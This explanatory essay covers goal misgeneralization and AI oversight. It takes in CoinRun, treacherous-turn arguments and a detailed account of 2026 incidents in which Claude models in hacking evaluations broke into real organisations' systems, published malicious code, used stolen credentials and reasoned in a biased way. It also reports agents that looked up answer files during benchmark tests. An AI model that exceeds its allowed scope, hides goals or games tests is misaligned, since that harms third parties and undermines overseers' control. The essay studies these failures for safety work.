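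Even entirely correct training feedback can fit several possible sets of preferences. Alice made no mistakes, and the assistant's developers did not reward the wrong thing, but her choices did not show which set of preferences she had, much as the ordinary ImageNet photographs did not show which of 50 classifiers would do best on pixelated images.

Goal misgeneralization differs from a loss of skill. An agent that Shah and colleagues studied in a simulated 3D world showed both. It had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order, and in training it could find the order by following an expert bot. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. This loss of skill is a counterexample to premise 2.

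They then restored its view and replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent skilfully followed this bot past every obstacle, collected one penalty after another, and scored far worse than an agent that moved at random. Its input at each step included the penalties, so it could in principle have learned from them that something was wrong. The agent kept its skill, as premise 2 requires, but did not do what its developers expected.

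Language models can learn an unintended goal from a few examples. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten sample dialogues in which the computer asked for the values of two unknown letters and then worked out a sum. Gopher correctly handled new sums with one or three unknowns. But when given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, its first reply was a question about the value of 6. The ten examples also fit the goal "ask at least one question, then answer".

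### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), which used a simple video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns 10 points and ends the level, and nothing else earns points.

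Researchers trained an agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels generated by a program. The levels varied greatly, but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The agent became good at reaching it. They then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It had apparently learned to go right, which in training was a perfect way to get the coin.

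Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and also tested the agent with an invisible coin. Its average score hardly changed, so when the agent did get a misplaced coin, it had probably just run into it on the way.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin much more often in the new levels, and higher percentages raised the rate further. In the DeepMind version, varying the coin's position within the last 20% of each level was enough for the agent to learn to find coins anywhere.

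This is encouraging because a little variety of the right kind solved the problem, although 100,000 levels that varied in everything else had not. The amount of variety needed also differed between games. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. They then let the cheese's position vary within a region around that corner, and the agent kept relying on the location until the region was quite large.

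Another experiment shows how hard it can be to tell what the agent has learned. The researchers made the wall at the end of the CoinRun level permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right. One part of this type of agent chooses actions, and another, the critic, estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. So the two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin, and a developer who looked only at the critic would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

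In another maze, an agent had learned to find a yellow diagonal line. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time. This wasn't clearly a mistake, since the training did not specify whether colour or shape mattered. Developers may not have decided what they want in situations they haven't imagined, so even a perfectly obedient system could surprise them.

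We can't tell from these experiments how common the problem is. The CoinRun researchers moved the coin in the new levels to test for it, and Shah and colleagues say they designed many of their own examples to show the effect. They add that every training process leaves many features of the world constant, such as the absence of a pandemic or a major war. Only some of these will matter, and nobody has a good list of the ones that will.

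Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, worked out how rare the revealing cases must be for a good training score to be uninformative. Call the unintended goal the proxy, let $\alpha$ be the share of training levels in which pursuing the proxy can lead to a bad result, and scale the reward so that it runs from 0 to 1. An agent that always pursues the proxy can then lose at most $\alpha$ of the average reward. Suppose the developers accept any agent whose score is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible one. If

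$$\alpha \leq \varepsilon,$$

they might accept an agent that pursues nothing but the proxy. For example, if goal and proxy come apart in 1% of levels and the developers accept a score within 2% of the best, the score alone can't rule such an agent out. This is a result about what is possible, and training may still produce the intended goal, as the CoinRun agents with 2% random coins mostly did. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains a related lemma: if the training environment is ambiguous between two substantially different goals, training may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one elsewhere.

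Abdel Sadek and colleagues also studied a remedy in which an adversary keeps choosing the training levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. An agent that ignores the cheese will therefore get more and more mazes with the cheese away from the corner. They proved that an agent that does nearly as well as possible against a perfect adversary will also score well on any other mix of the same levels. Practical versions of the method reduced goal misgeneralization but didn't always prevent it.

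The proof assumes that developers can create the revealing situations before they deploy the system, and can reward it correctly in them. Both are easy when developers only have to choose where to put some cheese. But they can't train a system on how it would use an invention that doesn't exist yet, and even in a simulation, someone would have to judge the right way to use it.

### How greater capability creates new situations

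In CoinRun, the researchers changed the game. An agent can also bring about a novel situation by becoming more capable, without anyone changing anything.

Shah and colleagues observed this in a small simulated forest. An agent earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were left. It learned continuously, with no separate test phase. At first it chopped so poorly that the forest was usually full, so any improvement brought more reward. Then it became good enough to cut down nearly every tree, and its reward stayed close to zero for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. In a version where an empty forest could not regrow, the agent destroyed it permanently. The agent's early experience had fitted both "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible", and only a skilled agent could reach the situation in which the two led to different behavior.

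Greater capability also gives an agent more options. An agent that makes a good choice from a small set of options may make a terrible one when it applies the same criterion to a larger set. Suppose an AI system runs a care home and always picks the plan that will lead residents to report the most contentment in their questionnaires. The scores in this table are invented.

| Plan | Reported contentment | Real value to residents |
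|---|---|---|
| Better meals | 5 | 5 |
| More family visits | 7 | 7 |
| Sedatives for everyone | 9 | −6 |
| Filling in the questionnaires itself | 10 | −2 |

At first the system can only order food and arrange visits. It arranges more visits, everyone is pleased, and reported contentment matches real value exactly. Later it gains access to the pharmacy and the home's records, and it starts filling in the questionnaires itself. When the managers notice and block this, it orders sedatives, which is worse. The system has stayed precise, reliable and correct about the consequences of every plan, and its criterion has not changed. Tests with meals and visits, however many the managers ran, could not have shown them what it would do once it could fill in questionnaires or order sedatives.

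The care-home system's estimates are already perfect, so more intelligence would only help it find more ways to raise the score. Better estimates would, however, help the earlier system, which searches a billion plans and picks one it has overrated.

Arbital's *Context disaster* applies this reasoning to AI development. A context disaster, in the article's sense, happens when an AI system is beneficial while it is weak and becomes harmful as it gains intelligence or power. Let $U$ be the criterion by which the system chooses, and $V$ the real value of the outcome to people, with zero for never having switched the system on. $\Pi_1$ is the set of plans available to it during development, and $\Pi_2$ is the larger set available later. Leaving out uncertainty about outcomes, the disaster occurs if

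$$V\Big(\arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi_1} U(\pi)\Big) > 0 \quad\text{but}\quad V\Big(\arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi_2} U(\pi)\Big) < 0,$$

where $\arg\max$ stands for the plan with the highest $U$. In the care home, the first value is 7 and the second is −2.

Developers will correct the bad behaviour they see, but each correction may block only one route to a high score. According to the article, if a system needed many corrections, a smarter version of it will probably find a route its developers missed. The managers of the care home had the same experience with the sedatives.

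Choosing from more plans can lead to a better result. If the plans' real values and the errors in scoring them followed independent bell curves, the highest-scoring plan would on average get better as the number of plans grew, though it would fall further short of its score. Harm comes from plans that score highly for reasons unrelated to what people want. The argument assumes that a large enough set will contain some of these plans and that the system's criterion won't exclude them. This seems likely for a crude criterion like a questionnaire score, but much less certain for a system that has learned in detail what the residents care about and acts on it.

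### Good behaviour under test

Arbital describes another route to a context disaster, in which the system behaves well on purpose. Suppose the system has a goal its developers would reject, and understands that they would change it if they found out. The best way to achieve the goal may then be to behave as they hope until they can no longer interfere. Nick Bostrom called this a "treacherous turn".

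According to what the philosopher John Danaher calls the safety test objection, developers can test an AI system rigorously in a restricted environment and release it only if it proves friendly. Yudkowsky replies with an analogy. Suppose someone is due to give you a billion dollars tomorrow, in a transaction that would let a con man steal ten billion from you. Today you repeatedly ask this person for a five-dollar bill and get one each time. Both an honest person and a con man would hand over the bills, so you have learned almost nothing about whether this person is honest.

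Bayes's rule makes this exact. Suppose overseers think there is a 10% chance that a system has a hidden goal of this kind. If systems with and without such a goal would both pass every test, the probability is still 10% after a thousand passes. But suppose a system with a hidden goal would give itself away in one test out of a hundred, independently each time. Its chance of passing a thousand tests would be

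$$0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004,$$

and the probability of a hidden goal would fall from 10% to about 1 in 200,000.

The value of the tests depends on how consistently a system with a hidden goal could hide it. A present system that is careless, or that can't always tell a test from real use, may well reveal the goal. A superintelligence as precise and reliable as the question supposes would do so much less often, so in this respect its reliability would make its test results less informative.

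Danaher worries that, on this view, no empirical evidence could ever rule out a treacherous turn. Yudkowsky agrees that the short-term effects of a system's outward behaviour could not rule one out, but he allows for other kinds of evidence. Developers might, for example, keep a permanent record of a system's reasoning, starting early enough to catch its first thought of hiding anything. The con-man argument explains why a friendly record would not rule out a hidden goal, but it gives no reason to think that a system has one.

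### Do values carry over as well as skills do?

The CoinRun agent had experienced only a video game. Language models learn from a vast amount of human writing, much of it about what people want and what they think is morally right, so their values might carry over to new situations far better than the agent's habit of running to the right did.

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), alignment researcher Nate Soares argues that capabilities generalize better than alignment, and that any workable alignment plan will probably have to deal with this. If he is right, a system that becomes much more capable will still have its skills in new situations but will no longer act on the intended values.

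Beren Millidge argues the opposite in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), mainly because judging an outcome is usually easier than bringing it about. Checking a proof is easier than finding one, and most people can recognise a good situation that they have no idea how to create. Young children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they can get it. In AI development, the reward model, which scores a language model's answers during training, is often a small addition to a large model that does the harder work of producing the answers. Language models also seem to judge right and wrong about as well as people do, having learned this from human writing with little extra effort.

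Millidge adds that a system can be cautious about values in a way it can't be about skills. If it is unsure whether an outcome is good, it can assume the outcome is bad and usually do fine. This would help a lot in novel situations if the system noticed they were novel. Some of the image classifiers discussed earlier were accurate but poor at telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

These are good reasons to expect a superintelligence to understand human values, even in situations nobody has met. But goal misgeneralization doesn't require misunderstanding, just as a chess program set to lose still needs to understand winning. Millidge says he doesn't fully understand how training gives a system values, as opposed to knowledge about them. He also accepts that a more powerful system pursuing a high score directly can find weaknesses in a reward model, which is roughly what happened in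 the care home.

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, written in 2026 by a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, explains why skills might generalise better than alignment. Suppose training leaves a model with the false idea that logarithms almost always start with the digit 2. When the model uses a logarithm to simulate a bridge in a storm, the simulation goes wrong. The model can trace the error, correct it and become more skilled without any help from its trainers.

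Suppose training leaves a model with a wish to be kind and also a slight wish to make people emotionally dependent on it, because its human raters rewarded some flattery. The second wish won't make any simulation fail. The model may notice it and decide to drop it or keep it, depending on the values it already has. The essay compares this to how people treat traits they got from evolution. They try to calm their nerves before a mathematics test, because a racing heart no longer helps them. But people who use contraception don't try to correct their desire for sex, although contraception defeats the purpose for which that desire evolved.

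The essay acknowledges a gap in this argument. If a model already wants to do what people would want, its mistakes about their wishes are factual errors, which it can find and correct as in the logarithm example, for instance by asking. The essay replies that trainers must first get this wish into the model, cleanly enough for it to outweigh the model's other goals. The disagreement with Millidge is therefore mostly about whether ordinary training already does this, and experiments can provide some evidence on that question.

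The best evidence on the optimistic side comes from OpenAI. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of the data in a normal reward-based training process with conversations in which they rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. The resulting model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 evaluations, and significantly worse on three. Its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points.

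In a stricter test, the special 5% consisted only of conversations about health. The model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations, including ones about deception and cheating on programming tasks. On impossible programming tasks, which a model can pass only by cheating, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400, a large improvement but still far from perfect.

Jagadeesh and colleagues checked several other explanations. The gains disappeared when they used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, so the topics alone didn't produce them. The model refused more requests (23.9% on the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2%), but it also did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when they counted only the questions that neither model refused. The researchers don't rule out that the model learned to recognise tests and behave well in them, and that this contributed to the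 gains. But it also improved on 14 of the 16 evaluations that drew on real users' conversations, although the average gain there was smaller, at 3.6 points.

The specially trained model's good behaviour also declined less when the researchers instructed both models to act as a bad medical adviser. Its average score on health evaluations fell from 0.455 to about 0.336, while the ordinary model's fell from 0.395 to 0.144.

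These results count against the idea that good values always stay within the domain where a model learned them. They are weaker evidence about a superintelligence, because people wrote the evaluations and knew what a good answer looked like. Training also didn't give the model the large new set of options that greater intelligence would, so the experiment is little help with the care home problem. Bad behaviour also spreads between domains. Jagadeesh and colleagues note that earlier researchers trained models to write insecure code and found that the models began to behave deceptively and give harmful advice on unrelated subjects.

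If values spread from one area to another, developers need to know which ones will spread and in which direction. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, measured how well they could predict this. They drew 66 values from the published document describing how Anthropic, another AI company, wants its models to behave. They then trained four open language models on one value at a time and tested how each round of training changed the model's support for the others. The tests consisted of 11,188 scenarios in which two values called for different actions.

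Forecasts of how training a model on one value would change its other values were almost useless when they assumed that values with similar descriptions would change together. Their rank correlation with the actual changes was 0.05. Forecasts based on the model's internal activity while it was applying each value did much better, at 0.45. The estimated maximum for forecasts of this type was about 0.89. A correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in rank, so even the better forecasts missed most of the effect of the training.

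Training a model to hold a good value can still have unwelcome side effects. Liu and colleagues mention earlier work in which training a model to be more empathetic made it more likely to promote conspiracy theories. Developers would be unlikely to predict this from a description of empathy alone. However, the pattern of which values resembled each other inside a model was much the same across all four models, with an average correlation of 0.84 between them. Developers might therefore be able to learn some of this pattern from one model and use it to make predictions about the next, at least if the two models are similar.

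## A case from 2026: AI agents told they were in a simulation that reached real systems

Researchers moved the coin in CoinRun deliberately. In 2026, a configuration error changed the conditions for several of Anthropic's AI agents, and nobody noticed until after the agents had broken into real organisations' computer systems.

Before releasing a Claude model, Anthropic tests how well the model can hack so that it can design suitable safeguards. Many of these tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model gets a fictional scenario and has to find secret information (the flag) by breaking into another machine on the network. In the exercises that went wrong, Claude was told in the prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the environment open to the internet. The prompt also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag.

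On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, describes six runs in which Claude entered the systems of three organisations. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, a single run from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

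### How the four models responded

Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a user of a fictional company's chat application. After about 1,800 unsuccessful actions, it found a real company with almost the same name, broke into its systems, downloaded user data and deleted records. It wrote in its reasoning that the website and its users were real, but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It did much the same in four separate runs, and it didn't stop in any of them on the grounds that the target was real.

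Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model, published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one of them leaked credentials that Mythos 5 used to enter a security company's database. Early in the run, the model had written that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if the internet was real. It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year as 2026, which was the correct year.

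An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, lost its target when the machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. It spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real and concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. It then broke into a company's system, thinking the system belonged to another contestant's exercise. Much later, it recognised the company's name, declared the system out of scope and stopped.

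In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target. It tried to end the exercise, but another configuration error kept the command from working. It tried seven more times, and between attempts it broke into a third party's machine and read someone's personal information. Anthropic has studied this incident less closely than the others.

### What was new about the situation

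Claude had probably met most parts of this situation before, but the combination was new. Simulated exercises are routine in its testing, and real websites are common. In its fuller assessment of September 9, Anthropic acknowledges that it had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no intended solution within its scope.

The signs really were mixed. The prompt said that there was no internet, and designers of such exercises often add realistic details, so a realistic website isn't proof of anything. The research model found genuine security certificates, which pointed to the real internet, but also replies that seemed to come back too fast for it. The lack of a permitted solution mattered too. Two of the models could no longer reach their targets, so the right thing to do was to give up, which is rarely a good answer in a test of hacking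 skill. (Anthropic isn't sure whether the Mythos 5 exercise had a solution like the one the model chose.)

Six of Claude's 141,006 runs were bad, or about one in 23,500. This low overall rate says little about how Claude would behave when these conditions occurred together, because in most of the other runs they presumably never did. In the terms of the earlier bound on failure rates, the untested share $q$ was small, but the failure rate within it turned out to be high.

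### From an operational failure to a fault in the models

On July 30, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had done what the exercise asked while believing, "arguably reasonably" but wrongly, that the systems they found were simulated. The company also noted that the newest of the three models it had identified by then was the one that stopped. It saw this as consistent with more advanced models responding better, but said it needed more tests to be confident.

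By August 31, Anthropic was describing both an operational failure and two faults in the models' behaviour (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). The September assessment examines the faults in detail. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other is recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also withdrew part of its earlier account, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed.

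These explanations are compatible. The configuration error explains how Claude reached the internet, and Anthropic still thinks proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. Biased reasoning and recklessness are meant to explain what Claude did once it had access.

Anthropic found evidence of bias when it took the outputs Mythos 5 had received during its run and showed them, one at a time, to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. For the research model, the figures were 66% and 31%, but both cover only the period when it was debating whether the system was real.

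Some of this gap may be reasonable. The fresh copies saw each output without the preceding context, while the model in the exercise had been told in its prompt that it had no internet access. Anyone who trusted that prompt should have needed more evidence to conclude that the internet was real. But Mythos 5 received a lot of that evidence over nearly 1,900 actions and never systematically tested whether the internet was real.

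### Restarting a run with edited evidence

A model's written reasoning may not show what caused its actions, so Anthropic also used a method called resampling. Researchers take the transcript of a run up to a chosen point, change something in it, and let the model continue from there many times. For longer continuations, another AI model simulates the computer systems, so no real system is at risk. If the model behaves differently than it does with the original transcript, the edit probably caused the change.

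In one experiment, researchers restarted Mythos 5 just before it committed to publishing the package. When they added evidence that the internet was real, the share of continuations in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But the model kept acting outside the exercise at about the same rate, roughly 45%.

Adding one line stating explicitly that the machine was on the public internet had much more effect. Mythos 5 then never published the package by its original route, though in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

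Reminders about the limits of the task quickly lost their effect. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the last thing it received was a message saying that only the named systems were in scope. The rate fell to 55% when it had taken one turn since the message, and to 40% after three turns. Without a reminder, the model never stopped. Anthropic suspects that the model's recent activity made it more likely to keep going, and found the same pattern in Opus 4.7 and the research model.

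The models also responded to different things. Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in about 69% of continuations, and further proof that the company was real made almost no difference. A banner forbidding access reduced the rate to 23%, and the remaining actions were mostly harmless reading. A firmer note from the operator reduced the rate to zero. Opus 4.7's behavior therefore depended mainly on whether it thought it had permission, but knowing this would not have justified assuming the same of Mythos 5.

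The research model's decision to stop looks less encouraging after resampling. The researchers restarted it at the moment it recognised the company and let it take up to ten more actions. It backed off in only 5.5% of continuations. If each further ten actions brought another independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the chance that it would stop within 500 actions would be

$$1 - 0.945^{50} \approx 0.94.$$

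But if the same considerations led the model to carry on each time, it might have carried on indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth. Either way, the original run was a poor guide to what the model would usually do next, and the hopeful comparison of July 30 was based on that one run.

Researchers added an instruction telling the same model that it could end the task without penalty if a fault in the environment had made the task impossible. When they restarted the model near the point where its target disappeared, it abandoned the task within four turns every time. This suggests that its behaviour depended heavily on having no acceptable way to fail.

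Resampling has weaknesses: the edited transcripts can't perfectly imitate the original environment, and a restarted model continues from its earlier actions, including any harmful ones. AI graders also classified most of the results. Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than the absolute rates, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient should affect both conditions about equally. Anthropic also examined the models' internal activity for signs that their statements didn't match what they had registered, but found only weak hints.

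### The replication

To measure how common the behaviour was, Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise in which the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. An AI auditor played the part of the surrounding world. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of 150 runs. The rate was 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models.

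In another test, models received ordinary software and data tasks that they couldn't complete without probing or breaking out of their closed environment. The table shows the share of runs in which each model did something severely harmful in the hacking exercise, or tried to cross the environment's boundary in the software and data tasks.

| Model | Severely harmful action | Attempt to cross the boundary |
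|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The newer models did much better than Mythos 5 in both tests. But in the hacking exercise they were no better than most of the Claude 4 models, so the improvement there is mainly because Mythos 5 did unusually badly. The improvement in the boundary test seems broader.

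Anthropic warns against taking the absolute rates at face value. The auditor actively tried to bring out bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates above what a fixed environment would produce. Nobody knows how often impossible tasks with unclear limits come up in real use. The setting was also simulated, and in every run with a severely harmful action, the model had correctly concluded that the infrastructure or the people it was dealing with were fake. That makes the actions less alarming than they would be against a real company, but a model that can't reliably tell real settings from simulated ones shouldn't treat its own conclusion as permission.

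A partial check comes from a separate incident in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during its own hacking tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations.

The institute then built 100 simulated scenarios of its own. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack an outside party with malicious code in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. Both teams found Mythos 5 to be the worst Claude model by far, but their rates for the newer models differ enormously. Anthropic counted a wider range of actions, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, Anthropic's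 33% and the institute's 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 are too far apart to be much help in predicting how often it would misbehave in a real exercise of this kind.

Claude shared this problem with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which attempted such an attack in 32% of the institute's runs, although it usually wrote in its reasoning that the results it was receiving were fabricated.

Järviniemi and colleagues can't rule out that the newer models behaved better because they more often recognised an alignment test. Some of the older models with low rates may have done less damage because they were less able to do it. When Opus 4.8 didn't complete an attack, its reasoning mostly mentioned practical obstacles rather than harm or the limits of the task.

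In one experiment, the institute compared Mythos 5's answers with its actions. Researchers restarted the real run with up to 16 added pieces of information indicating that the person it was targeting was real and had nothing to do with the exercise. With all 16 included, the model consistently answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When left to continue the task, it carried on with the attack in every run. After the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. This is a worse result than Anthropic's, in which one unambiguous line stopped the original plan every time. The institute restarted its run when Mythos 5 was already about to act, so a tendency to continue what it had started may explain some of the difference.

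### Looking for the cause in training

Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5. The training for one included a few tasks that taught it to respect boundaries. In a typical task, a legitimate obstacle made success impossible, and the model earned a reward only if it accepted failure and didn't try to get around the obstacle. Anthropic left these tasks out of the other version's training, partly because it had weak evidence that they made the model lazy.

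The version without the boundary tasks scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic chose it as the finished Mythos 5. The company now considers leaving out the tasks a mistake. Like the image classifiers with nearly equal scores, the two versions differed in ways the available tests were too coarse to detect reliably.

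In a follow-up experiment, researchers resumed Mythos 5's training from a checkpoint midway through, using a broader set of alignment tasks. They scored biased reasoning in 12 simulated scenarios on a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is best. The checkpoint averaged about 5.2, the finished Mythos 5 averaged 4.1, and the model trained on the additional tasks averaged 2.8. This kind of training appears to help in scenarios that resemble the incidents, but the experiment doesn't show what the retrained model would have done in the original run.

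Anthropic did not trace the behavior to a single cause. Milder forms of biased reasoning, such as arguing that a shortcut was technically within the rules, appeared in roughly 2 to 4% of training episodes. They did not become more common as training went on, though they should have if the rewards were directly encouraging them. The company also suspects that flawed training tasks, in which a model could earn a reward by cheating, taught models to cross boundaries more generally.

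Another possible cause is that Claude was trained in environments where "this is a simulation" was usually true. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified a reckless or dishonest act by claiming that the website or program it was using was fake. The claim was correct, so those episodes couldn't show that the habit was dangerous. Anthropic thinks that its models may lean towards concluding that they are in a simulation whenever they are uncertain, much as the CoinRun agent ran to the right.

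Biased reasoning can't be the whole explanation, though. Mythos 5 scored slightly better on it, on average, than the Claude 4 models tested, but it took severely harmful actions two to four times as often as the four Claude 4 models in the replication. Its greater skill and persistence may have made the same kind of reasoning more dangerous.

### What carried over and what did not

The models remained skilled and persistent when conditions changed. They worked for between 10 and 34 hours in each run and found ways around one obstacle after another, but they misjudged where they were and what they were allowed to do there. This resembles goal misgeneralization, because finding the flag by any available means and finding it within the exercise had normally led to the same actions.

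Greater ability would not automatically fix this problem in a superintelligence. A superintelligence would presumably be much better at telling a real network from a simulated one. But Mythos 5 already read most of the evidence correctly when it saw each piece in isolation, and it could say that an attack would harm a real person while continuing the attack. It didn't act on those judgements. Mythos 5.1, also a highly capable model, did better, so capability doesn't make this failure inevitable either.

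There are reasons to stay closer to Anthropic's original explanation. These were hacking exercises without the usual safeguards, with a false statement in the prompt and, in some cases, no way to succeed. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the summer's incidents at several organisations were different failures that shared a lack of monitoring. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to conduct a cyberattack. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) does report that Claude worked around restrictions in other settings, but describes those cases as much less severe, with minimal effects.

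However, a novel situation will often include someone else's mistake, and overseers need to know how a system will respond to it. The UK testers had relied on the model's judgement more than they realised. According to Cyber Daily, the institute said it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training needed explicit instructions to avoid manipulating people. Anthropic now asks testers to check that each exercise has a solution and to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment, which may be false.

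The failure was partly foreseeable, because Anthropic had seen milder versions of both faults in earlier models. One of those models had called price-fixing unethical and then found reasons to engage in it during a business simulation. The company knew roughly what kind of failure to expect, but not how severe it could be or which conditions would cause it.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, agreed to investigate the four incidents with wide access to transcripts and staff, but had published no findings on them by early December 2026. Its October report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied only on an internal Anthropic report from August. Anthropic has made the simulated exercises a standard part of its pre-release tests, so its future models will be tested on the combination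 of an impossible task and mixed signs of simulation. The company expects that other gaps in its testing remain.

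## Whether more capable language models have become more predictable

Mythos 5.1 behaved better than Mythos 5, but two models are too few to show a trend. Researchers have measured several generations of language models, so they can check whether models have become more predictable as they have become more capable. They need more than success rates to do this, because two agents with the same rate can fail in very different ways.

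Suppose agents A and B each attempt 100 tasks. Agent A always fails the same 10 and always succeeds at the other 90. Agent B can do all of them, but each attempt independently has a 10% chance of failing.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 90% | 90% |
| Tasks passed five times out of five | 90% | 59% |
| Tasks passed at least once in five attempts | 90% | 99.999% |

The 59% is $0.9^5$. Agent A's owner can list the ten tasks it fails and give them to a person, but Agent B's owner can't do this because any task might fail next time.

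One advantage of agent B is that repeating a task can correct its mistakes. If its owner runs each task five times and takes the most common answer, that answer will be right about 99.1% of the time, while agent A will repeat its mistakes. But this works only for tasks that can be repeated, so it doesn't help if the agent deletes a database on its first attempt.

Even agent A is predictable only on the 100 tasks people have tried. To forecast how it will perform on a new task, they would need to know what its ten failures have in common.

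### How researchers measure an agent's reliability

Rabanser and colleagues measure four aspects of an agent's behaviour separately from its accuracy: consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability and safety. To score a whole test, they average the consistency formula given earlier over all $T$ tasks, with $\hat{p}_t$ as the share of successful runs on task $t$:

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat{p}_t-1)^2.$$

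If $\hat{p}_t$ is each task's true success rate, agent A scores 1 and agent B scores 0.64. With five runs per task, agent B would score about 0.71 on average, because a few runs tend to make an agent look more consistent than it is.

The overall reliability score leaves out safety because an average could hide a rare disaster. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, a 2026 survey, likewise notes that most failures of AI agents are harmless but a few are catastrophic.

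The February 2026 version of the study covered 14 models. The final version covers 15, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo, released in early 2024, to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model worked on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where the agent can change bookings and issue refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the remaining 26.

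They ran each task five times under the same conditions. They also tried five rewordings of each task, changed details such as field names and date formats, and made the agent's tools fail with 20% probability. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded.

The agents were tested with the random element in a model's choice of words turned off where possible. The results still varied, because computers round numbers and a busy server may add them up in a different order each time. The tiny difference this makes can change one word, and the agent may then take a different route through the task. Agents may be less consistent than these results suggest when the random element is turned on, as it often is in normal use.

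The measurements also needed correction. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the results, explains that the February formula gave a task a consistency score of zero unless all five runs had the same outcome. An agent that succeeded in four of five runs therefore scored the same as one that succeeded in two or three. The corrected formula gives four successes a score of 0.36.

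The team also found that agents could access GAIA's answers. One file contained them, some file paths revealed the test's name, and several websites hosted copies, which some agents went directly to. An agent that looks up the answers can be highly accurate and consistent, but its record doesn't show how it would perform on tasks whose answers aren't online. The final version closes these loopholes.

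### Mixed results over two years

The worry that better models might be less reliable is older than these agents. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, by Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, appeared in Nature in 2024. It concerned models that developers have long since replaced, so it is mainly of historical interest.

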